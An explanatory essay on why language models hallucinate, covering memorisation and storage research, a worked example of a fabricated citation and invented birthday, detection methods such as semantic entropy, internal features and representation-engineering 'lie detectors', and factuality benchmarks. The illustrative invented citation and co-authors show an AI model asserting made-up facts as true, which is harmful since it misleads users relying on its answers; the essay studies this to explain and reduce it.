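A system can label its guesses only if guessing differs in some way from recalling. Karpathy is right that a language model follows the same procedure whether its answer turns out true or false, but the probabilities can have different origins. Those for Einstein's birthday reflect a date that the model has stored from its training text, while those for Ruth Pargeter's reflect only what birthdays usually look like.

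Memorisation means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them. Generalisation means applying patterns from many examples to a new case. The two are harder to separate than they sound, partly because researchers use "memorisation" in two senses.

### Two senses of memorisation

In one sense, a model has memorised a text if it can reproduce it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) splits a passage of training text into an opening of k tokens and a continuation. The continuation is extractable if the model, given the opening and always picking the most probable next token, produces it exactly. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces "555-6789" when given "My phone number is", the number is extractable.

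The researchers tested the GPT-Neo models, whose training text is public, on continuations of 50 tokens. The test sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so the trends matter more than the totals. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that the models could reproduce by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in the training text or when the model was given a longer opening. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the sample when given 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent when given 450.

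A model can also complete a passage it has never seen, such as a run of consecutive numbers. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that every claim of extraction needs a comparison with text the model was not trained on. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 newer ones. For continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84 per cent. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. A short correct answer is therefore weak evidence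 that the model stored it.

The other sense of memorisation is counterfactual. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compared a model's chance of labelling an example correctly when the training set includes that example with its chance when the training set lacks it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to text. For a document x, they define

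mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They trained 400 small models on each of three collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and 300 had not. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. A notice about new stock options, which had many near copies in the collection, scored 0.04.

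Repetition makes text easier to extract but lowers its counterfactual score, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of copies. Einstein's birthday is heavily memorised by the extraction measure but hardly at all by the counterfactual one, since no single document matters. A birthday that appears once could have a high counterfactual score and still be difficult to extract.

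Training hundreds of models is impractical at the size of current chatbots, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that needs less computation. Training many models can also show how much a training document helps a model predict a different text. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most new articles, any single training document made almost no difference to the prediction. The largest effects were between near-identical texts, such as two websites' versions of one agency report. Effects were even smaller for articles written by Grover, a news-generating model, than for the new articles. This fits the idea that generated text mostly draws on patterns shared by many documents, but the analysis covered only part of Grover's training text and could have missed some sources.

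### Why rare examples need memorising

Feldman proved that accurate prediction can require memorisation. Suppose a program learns to label photographs of birds, and its training set of n photographs contains exactly one of an unusual kind. Storing that label will help if the kind turns up about once in every n photographs, but will gain almost nothing if the photograph is an oddity that never recurs. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a program has to store the useless labels to avoid missing the useful ones.

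How much accuracy a program loses by not fitting examples of rare kinds depends on how many rare kinds there are. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A program that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a task where even the best program is wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

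Feldman's theorem is about assigning labels, but its reasoning also applies to facts that appear once in a model's training text. If a surveyor's birthday appears only in a single obituary, the model can't infer it from what it knows about other surveyors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in terms of compression: a model has to store each arbitrary fact separately, because such facts share no pattern that would let it store many of them together.

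A model can also use stored facts to make correct statements that appear nowhere in its training text, so a new statement is not necessarily an invention. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen. For instance, a model that has stored a surveyor's birthday and learned the dates of the zodiac can give her star sign, even if no document mentions it.

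### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled collections of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

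To measure memorisation without generalisation, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole sequence 704. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress text needs −log₂ p bits for a sequence to which the model gives probability p. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the program needs 100 bits, so the model must have stored the other 604.

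As the training set grew, the total amount stored levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised this average only to 3.83. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the random sequences.

The exact figure depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for factual storage, based on the two earlier estimates.

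Lack of storage capacity doesn't explain the invented birthday. A date in the year takes about 8.5 bits, so the model's 14 billion bits could hold some 1.6 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else and the names took no space. Pargeter's birthday was missing from the model because it was not in its training data.

Space does matter for facts that the training text contains. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it has to discard nearly everything specific to individual passages. In their experiments on real text, models memorised passages until they reached their storage limit. With more text, memorisation fell and prediction of new text improved, perhaps because the models had to share information between passages. On the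 largest training sets, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, which probably explains why commercial models can look so different. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, with a later novel by the same author for comparison. The model gave passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older book a higher probability than any original passage in the newer one. They found almost no memorisation of another book, *Killer Instinct*. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that a program could reconstruct a heavily memorised book from a single opening passage.

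But most of what the model had stored about *The Da Vinci Code* would almost never appear in ordinary use. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word. The least probable memorised passages had a probability of about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A model can therefore contain information about a text and still almost always generate something else. The same could happen with a fact, although these experiments tested only passages.

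### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often say that a model without a stored answer interpolates between examples, or that it goes wrong because it extrapolates beyond them. The usual definition treats each example as a point in space and draws the convex hull around all the points. On a flat surface, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it contains every weighted average of the points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A prediction for a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

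Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition almost nothing modern models do is interpolation. A point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the examples in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of examples is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if it is below. That threshold is about 51 examples for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

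The same pattern appears in photographs, including in the representations that a trained network computes from them. When 10 of the network's 512 dimensions were chosen at random, about 90 per cent of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the convex hull of the training photographs. That share fell to 26 per cent with 20 dimensions and 1 per cent with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also found new images outside the hull, both as pixels and in networks' internal representations. The networks classify such images well, so extrapolation in this sense is not a sign of failure.

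The main objection is that the hull is the wrong measure when data lie on a curved surface. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the example of mobile phones, whose positions in three-dimensional space all lie close to the Earth's surface. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the hull of a million phones would have flat faces just below the ground. A new phone in the middle of London would be outside the hull, even with thousands of others nearby.

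Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a surface inside small image classifiers. He trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer into a few and then restore them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed spaces, nearly all new images fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. An image's distance from the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether it fell inside the hull.

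The objection is persuasive, because the hull explains little about errors and distance explains more. But these experiments all concern images, so it is uncertain how far they apply to language models. Ord also proposes a third category, hyperpolation, for predictions in directions along which the examples don't vary. In 2024 he saw the lack of new mathematical and scientific results from generative models as a sign that they were poor at hyperpolation. Models have since produced many new mathematical results, so that evidence is out of date.

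### A fabricated citation

Suppose a user asks for a source for the claim that people born in autumn are more likely to become surveyors. The model cites "Season of birth and choice of occupation: a cohort study", by a real epidemiologist, in volume 43 of a real journal, dated 2014. The article doesn't exist, but the citation is a good generalisation from real references, because every part of it follows a pattern in them. The epidemiologist studies birth cohorts, and the journal publishes such studies. Titles in the field often give a topic, then a colon and a method. The journal adds one volume a year, and volume 43 is correct for 2014.

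An invented citation is false because no pattern determines which plausible articles somebody actually wrote. A field with 1,000 lead authors, 50 journals and 20 years of publication has a million possible combinations of author, journal and year. If the field produced 5,000 articles, at most 0.5 per cent of those combinations match a real one, even before we consider titles. Patterns can improve the odds, since authors favour certain journals, but even an expert who knew the field's habits perfectly would have to look up or remember which articles exist.

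This citation recombines familiar parts, but whether it counts as interpolation depends on how we represent references. Suppose we describe each reference by a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every author and every journal. A weighted average of training references has a one for both this author and this journal only if every reference given any weight pairs them. The new citation is therefore outside the hull unless some training reference already pairs them. A learned representation that arranged authors and journals by topic might instead place it among the real references. In either space, a genuine article by the same author in the same journal would occupy much the same position, so the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation can't separate a true citation from a false one.

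Observed fabrications fit this account. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical articles, and described some of the results as "plausible inventions assembled from real components". The models rarely repeated fabrications already in print, which suggests that they composed new ones.

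Among 7,581 references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1 per cent and the year in 95.8 per cent. The full list of authors was correct in only 51.7 per cent, partly because one wrong name made the whole list count as wrong. Usually the model recalled the first author and invented the others, so the same reference often contained both real and invented names. The model can probably use a title to predict the journal, but not the later authors. It probably recalls the first author more easily because articles often cite a work by its first author and "et al.", so that name appears more often in the training text.

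Identifiers show this mixture too. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, followed by a database number that belongs to an article on orthodontics.

### Frequency and new facts

If true answers depend on storage, they should be more common when a fact appears more often in training or when the model has more room to store it. Miao and Kearns's experiments support the first prediction, as their models hallucinated less when more facts recurred in training. For real facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model with about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. On the second prediction, Topaz and colleagues found that the smallest model from each developer gave the fewest references to real articles with a working identifier.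 This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because models of different sizes can differ in other ways too.

Teaching a model new facts after pretraining can make it less reliable. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a base model factual questions many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

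The models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones that the base model could answer. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the models had learned mainly the known examples.

A plausible explanation is that each unknown example rewards the model for giving an answer that its stored knowledge doesn't support. The model learns the fact, but it also learns to answer when it lacks that support. The experiment shows that training on true sentences can increase hallucination. It used one model and short factual questions, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

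### False memorisation and false generalisation

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) divides hallucinations into false memorisation and false generalisation. In false memorisation, the answer conflicts with a fact in the training data. These errors can in principle be corrected, because the model has only finitely many training examples to fit. In false generalisation, the model wrongly extends what it has learned to a new case. Like Bang and colleagues, Xu treats outdated answers as a separate problem.

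Xu considers false generalisation inevitable. A useful system must handle cases outside its training data. Many rules fit the same data but disagree about new cases, so the data can't guarantee that the system has learned the right one. This matters most in what Xu calls an open world, where the future may not resemble the past and nobody has fixed the tasks in advance. Bertrand Russell's turkey, for example, is fed at the same time each day and expects this to continue until the day the farmer kills it. Training a second model to catch the errors doesn't remove the problem, because that model must also generalise.

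Xu argues that requiring a model to say "I don't know" whenever the training data don't contain the answer is too restrictive. A model that had learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself would then have to refuse to double 1.

The argument establishes that a system which generalises in an open world will sometimes be wrong, but not that it must invent birthdays. Doubling follows a rule and Pargeter's birthday doesn't, so a model could answer a question about doubling and decline one about the birthday without losing any ability to generalise. Xu similarly concedes that, on problems nobody can solve, a model can avoid error by admitting that it has no solution. The remaining errors occur when a pattern seems to apply but fails, as can happen when a model infers someone's nationality from a surname.

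The classification also has trouble with some common cases. Xu describes false generalisation as failing to give an answer that is absent from the training data but that a person could infer. This doesn't fit 9 October, which nobody could infer. For the invented co-authors, the category depends on whether the full list of names was in the training data, which we can't tell from the output alone. Correcting false memorisation may also require a much larger model, because a model can store so little for each token of its training text.

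### What each view predicts

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is mainly a statistical error. If so, it should be most common for facts that are rare or missing in the training text and that follow no pattern, and the evidence supports this well. Limited storage and unreliable recall better explain the garbled references, which the singleton rate doesn't cover.

The sampling view predicts that invented content will have the same regularities as true content, and the fabricated citation shows that it can. Karpathy makes the stronger claim that the model does the same thing in both cases. The procedure is the same, but the answers depend on different things. A model retrained without any documents about Einstein would lose his birthday, whereas there were never any documents about Pargeter to remove. Supporters can reply that the training text narrows the set of possible worlds more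 for Einstein than for Pargeter. Forgotten facts are harder for them to explain. If the training text gives a date and the model fails to store it, the model will generate worlds that the text had ruled out, so its samples will reflect the limits of its memory as well as gaps in the evidence.

The view that the fault lies in the assertion makes no prediction about where content comes from, but it does require an assistant to present supported and unsupported claims differently. In the references, the assistant would have to do this within a single line, stating the title, journal and first author as fact and marking the remaining names as guesses.

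## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it invents

An assistant needs some signal that separates invented co-authors from recalled ones if it is to mark only the invented names in a reference as guesses. If language models have such a signal, developers can correct confident invention by training assistants to use it. If not, somebody has to check each answer against an outside source. Researchers have looked for the signal in a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly and in the activity inside the network.

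### Semantic entropy

Invented answers tend to vary when a model is asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D.

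Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore measures variation in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy.

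The entropy is

SE = −Σ_c P(c) × ln P(c)

where c is a group and P(c) its probability. If the software doesn't reveal token probabilities, P(c) can simply be the group's share of the ten samples, which worked about as well.

Suppose a model gives the same date for Einstein's birthday ten times. All the answers fall into one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is −ln 1 = 0. If it gives ten different dates for Ruth Pargeter's, each group has a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.30. A split of seven answers to three gives 0.61. Ten samples can't give a result above 2.30, even if the model spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates and the true entropy is ln 365, or about 5.90. Ten different answers therefore show that the model doesn't give a consistent date, but not how many dates it could give.

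Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy computed from the exact wording averaged 0.691. The results hardly changed with the size or make of the model. These scores understate how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including kinds of error that the method isn't designed to find.

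A score of 0.79 is still too low for reliable labels on individual answers. If ten of 100 answers are invented and false, a detector of roughly this quality might flag seven of them, along with 27 of the 90 correct answers. Three of the 66 unflagged answers would be wrong, an error rate of about 4.5 per cent instead of 10. These flags would be more useful than a general notice under every answer, but most of the flagged answers would be correct.

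Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by mentioning different things. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The entropy across the new answers and the original claim predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

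### Stable errors and false alarms

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. If several pages in the training text give Pargeter's birthday as 9 November, all ten answers may be 9 November, and the entropy will be 0, as it is for Einstein. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and their definition of confabulation excludes errors learned from bad data, systematic reasoning failures, and false answers that training rewarded. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* raises the same problem for explanations, which can have low entropy and still be invalid.

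*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no "stable underlying semantic belief". That describes well what the method detects, and it explains why the method misses false beliefs that are stable.

Post-training may make invented answers harder to detect from entropy by making them less varied. If an assistant with no information about Pargeter answered "3 July" nine times out of ten, the entropy would be only 0.33.

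The method also raises false alarms. In one case, a model correctly gave 1998 as the year BSkyB launched its digital service, but some samples added the day, 1 October. The grouping step treated the year and the full date as different answers, so the method predicted a confabulation. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name any European river, could also produce high entropy without any error.

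### Asking the model

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether it knows. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two versions of this in 2022. In the first, P(True), developers show the model several of its own answers and ask whether the most probable one is true. The probability it assigns to "True" serves as its confidence. In the second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they train a model to predict from the question whether it would answer correctly. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with methods based on both.

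In the 2024 tests, P(True) averaged 0.698, even though its prompt included up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts. Its score improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's much larger models. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than the 2022 work had suggested, but that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". In other words, the variation among a model's answers contains information about what it doesn't know, which the model doesn't fully use when asked directly.

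### Features for known and unknown names

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these activations for a sign that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and many features respond to something people can interpret, such as the sentiment of a sentence.

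The researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this division is rough, because a model can get a fact right by guessing. They then looked for features that were active on one group of names and inactive on the other, and selected those that best separated the two groups across all four kinds of name.

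One of the resulting features responds to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The second feature also responds to "Turquoise Submarine", which is not a Beatles song. Both kinds of feature behaved as expected on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether the features affect what the model does, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them in the chat versions of the models. With the unknown-name feature strengthened, the smaller model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when that feature was strengthened. Across all the questions, though, strengthening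 the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Removing the unknown-name feature reduced them much more.

Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, are part of the explanation. Some heads extract facts about a name and move them to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known ones.

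The interventions were large, about twice the usual size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in the larger model. But the experiment is good evidence that the features influence refusals rather than merely accompany them. It also qualifies Karpathy's claim that a model does the same thing whether its answer is right or wrong. The researchers found the features in the base model, so pretraining alone had produced an internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. Fine-tuning then seems to have connected this difference to the assistant's refusals.

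Gemma 2 makes poor use of the difference when it reports on its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed this answer only a little.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that predicts errors on questions the model did answer. The best one, in an earlier Gemma chat model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It needs only one pass through the question, before the answer begins, so it takes much less compute than sampling ten answers. On ordinary text, the same feature activates on missing information, for instance in a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

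### How recognition misfires

A model can recognise a name without having stored the fact that a user asks for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and found that it declines to answer by default. Features that respond to known names suppress this default, which allows the model to answer questions about familiar people but can also lead it to answer when it hasn't stored the relevant fact.

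The mechanism works well for Einstein, whose name and birthday the model has both stored, and for a complete stranger, whose name activates none of the known-name features that suppress a refusal. It fails when the name is familiar but the model has not stored the requested fact. The features still suppress the refusal, so the model continues with whatever is most plausible. Sify, a technology site, describes an example from the study in which the model was asked for a paper by a researcher it recognised and guessed one that fitted his field. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

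The same mechanism might explain the three false titles for Kalai's dissertation, if the chatbots had stored something about Kalai but not the title. Confirming this would require tracing the chatbots' computations.

If the account is right, an assistant is most likely to invent a birthday for someone whom the training text mentions often without giving a date of birth. It should decline more readily when asked about Pargeter. The singleton rate doesn't predict this difference, because it concerns how many facts are missing, not how familiar the names are. To correct the fault, developers would also need a finer signal than name recognition, since the model has to distinguish a stored title from a missing one by the same author.

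### The claim that models are lying

Before his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander had linked hallucination to deception-related activity inside models in another post on the blog, *The Road To Honest AI*. That post takes the idea from a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors. The paper introduced "representation engineering", a set of methods for finding and changing the directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts.

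The researchers gave a model true statements and instructed it to be honest in one condition and dishonest in the other. They compared the activations in the two conditions and extracted a direction that they interpreted as honesty. On new examples, they could use this direction to identify, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, which instruction the model had received. They then built a lie detector that adds up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token, and observed that it responded to hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods.

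The 90 per cent figure applies only to cases where models were told to be dishonest. The researchers reported the response to hallucinations as an observation and gave no comparable accuracy figure. *The Road To Honest AI* goes further, concluding that the honesty pattern weakens "whenever" models hallucinate and that they are therefore lying.

The detector may be responding partly to uncertainty, as one of the paper's own examples suggests. A model playing a student truthfully tells a teacher that the student's grade was a D-, yet the detector shows some dishonesty at the grade. At that point, the model gives D a probability of 39.8 per cent, C 37.3, B 11.6 and A 11.3. The researchers took this as a sign that the model might have lied, but a model with no information about a birthday also divides its probability among several answers.

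The detector also responded to passages in which the model discussed lying, so it may respond to the topic of lying as well as to lying itself. The direction could also indicate that the model is writing in the voice of an unreliable character, because the two instructions call for different kinds of speaker. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the detector's response to an invented birthday when the model states it as fact, labels it as a guess, or gives it to a character in a story. If the detector responded equally to all three, it would not be detecting an attempt to deceive.

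*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to Alexander's post, argues that the paper he describes doesn't show that its method adds much to linear probes, a well-known older technique. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) objects that most earlier studies confuse hallucination with intentional deception. The evidence supports the claim that activations can differ between supported and invented answers, which is weaker than Alexander's claim.

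### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, using examples labelled true or false. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a related classifier, SAPLMA, to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations. Because it succeeded, they suggested that a model may "know" when it is hallucinating.

Probes often become less accurate on questions unlike those they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on each model's final activations to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. It performed worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy did better whether or not the sets matched, and it needs no labelled examples.

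*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found the same weakness in detectors designed for wide use, whose success on familiar data did not carry over to other kinds of data. One of them, ReDeEP, is for systems that answer from retrieved documents and had achieved leading results on two public collections of such answers. SAPLMA performed about as well as ReDeEP.

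One likely reason probes fail on new kinds of question is that they learn shortcuts. If most of the wrong answers in the training examples concern obscure songs, a probe can score well by recognising obscure songs, which won't help it with court cases. Ferrando and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring each feature to work for players, films, cities and songs, but all their questions were short and factual. Developers continue to propose detectors that use internal activity. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes one meant to stop false output before it reaches the user. For any such detector, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question matters more than accuracy on the data used to build it.

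### When automatic detection is possible

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether even a detector with unlimited time and computing power could succeed. They treat a possible world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of candidate worlds but no information about which one is actual. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would generate any particular statement. After each step, it must judge whether the model ever generates a falsehood. It succeeds if its judgments are all correct from some point on.

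"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a detector given only true statements as examples can learn to recognize hallucinations exactly when those statements would be enough to identify the actual world. Gold and Angluin had already shown in learning theory that such identification is impossible for most collections of candidates.

For example, suppose the statements are numbered. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In a final world, every statement is true. The model generates every statement, so it is free of hallucinations only in the final world.

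Now suppose an adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly. The detector would receive the same input in world 1, so it must eventually report hallucinations. The adversary then switches to statement 2 until the detector reports hallucinations again, then to statement 3, and so on forever. The detector eventually receives every statement, so the actual world is the final one, where the model never errs. But the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often, so it never settles on the right verdict.

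(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements in each world are the multiples of some number, and they say that no detector exists for it. That appears to be a mistake. The smallest multiple is the number itself, so once it has appeared, the detector can identify the world.)

The difficulty disappears if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. It can then report hallucinations as soon as the model generates one of those statements, and report none until then. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection with such labels is possible for every countable collection of worlds. They take this as support for training models on human feedback, and cite experiments in which language models were poor at judging other models' answers without outside help.

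The positive result has limited practical use because it assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. Even then, a verdict of "no hallucinations" is never final, since the next label could overturn it. The negative result is also narrow, because it concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood and leaves out prompts and the model's internal activity. It therefore doesn't rule out a detector that sorts individual answers better than chance, as semantic entropy does.

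Semantic entropy can work without labels because it measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, and they often vary when the model lacks a fact. But if a model has wrongly stored 9 November as Pargeter's birthday, and nothing else it has stored conflicts with that date, its answers and activations may look just as they would if the date were correct. Correcting that error requires a source outside the model.

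## How factuality is measured and what the scores show

Every test of factuality compares a model's answers with a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a document in the prompt or pages on the web. Scores depend heavily on the test's design. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1 per cent on an older test of long answers, even without web search. On the paper's own, harder test, the same family of models had rates of 65 to 85 per cent.

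### Short questions with one answer

In the simplest design, used by SimpleQA, a model answers short factual questions and a second model compares each answer with a key. Each SimpleQA question has a single answer that should not change over time, so grading takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. But the test is now too easy for models that can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1 per cent right, and an estimated 3 per cent of the benchmark is faulty, so a better system could gain only about two points.

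*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a harder test of the same kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions, generated by a language model from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It tests the facts a model has stored. The company argues that these matter even when a model can search, because the model needs them to choose the right search terms. If a user asks about "MCP" and clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a search for "Multi Client Persistence" will not help.

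Artificial Analysis reports three numbers for each model:

- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)
- index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0. It uses the same scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

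The three numbers can rank models in opposite orders. The table compares two invented models on 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 21 | 14 | 65% | 60% | 44 | 24% |
| Model B | 10 | 1 | 89 | 10% | 1% | 9 | 9% |

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model answered correctly. Model A failed to give the right answer to 35 questions and answered 21 of those wrongly, so its rate is 60 per cent. Model B failed on 90 and answered only one of those wrongly, so its rate is about 1 per cent, but the model is of little use to anyone who wants answers. Of all the answers model A gave, 24 per cent were false, not 60 per cent.

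The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If model A correctly answered one of the 14 questions on which it abstained, it would have 21 wrong answers among 34 failures. Its hallucination rate would rise to 62 per cent, while its index would rise to 45. The hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

### A year of scores

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The most accurate models at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to guess when they didn't know the answer. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an index of 44.

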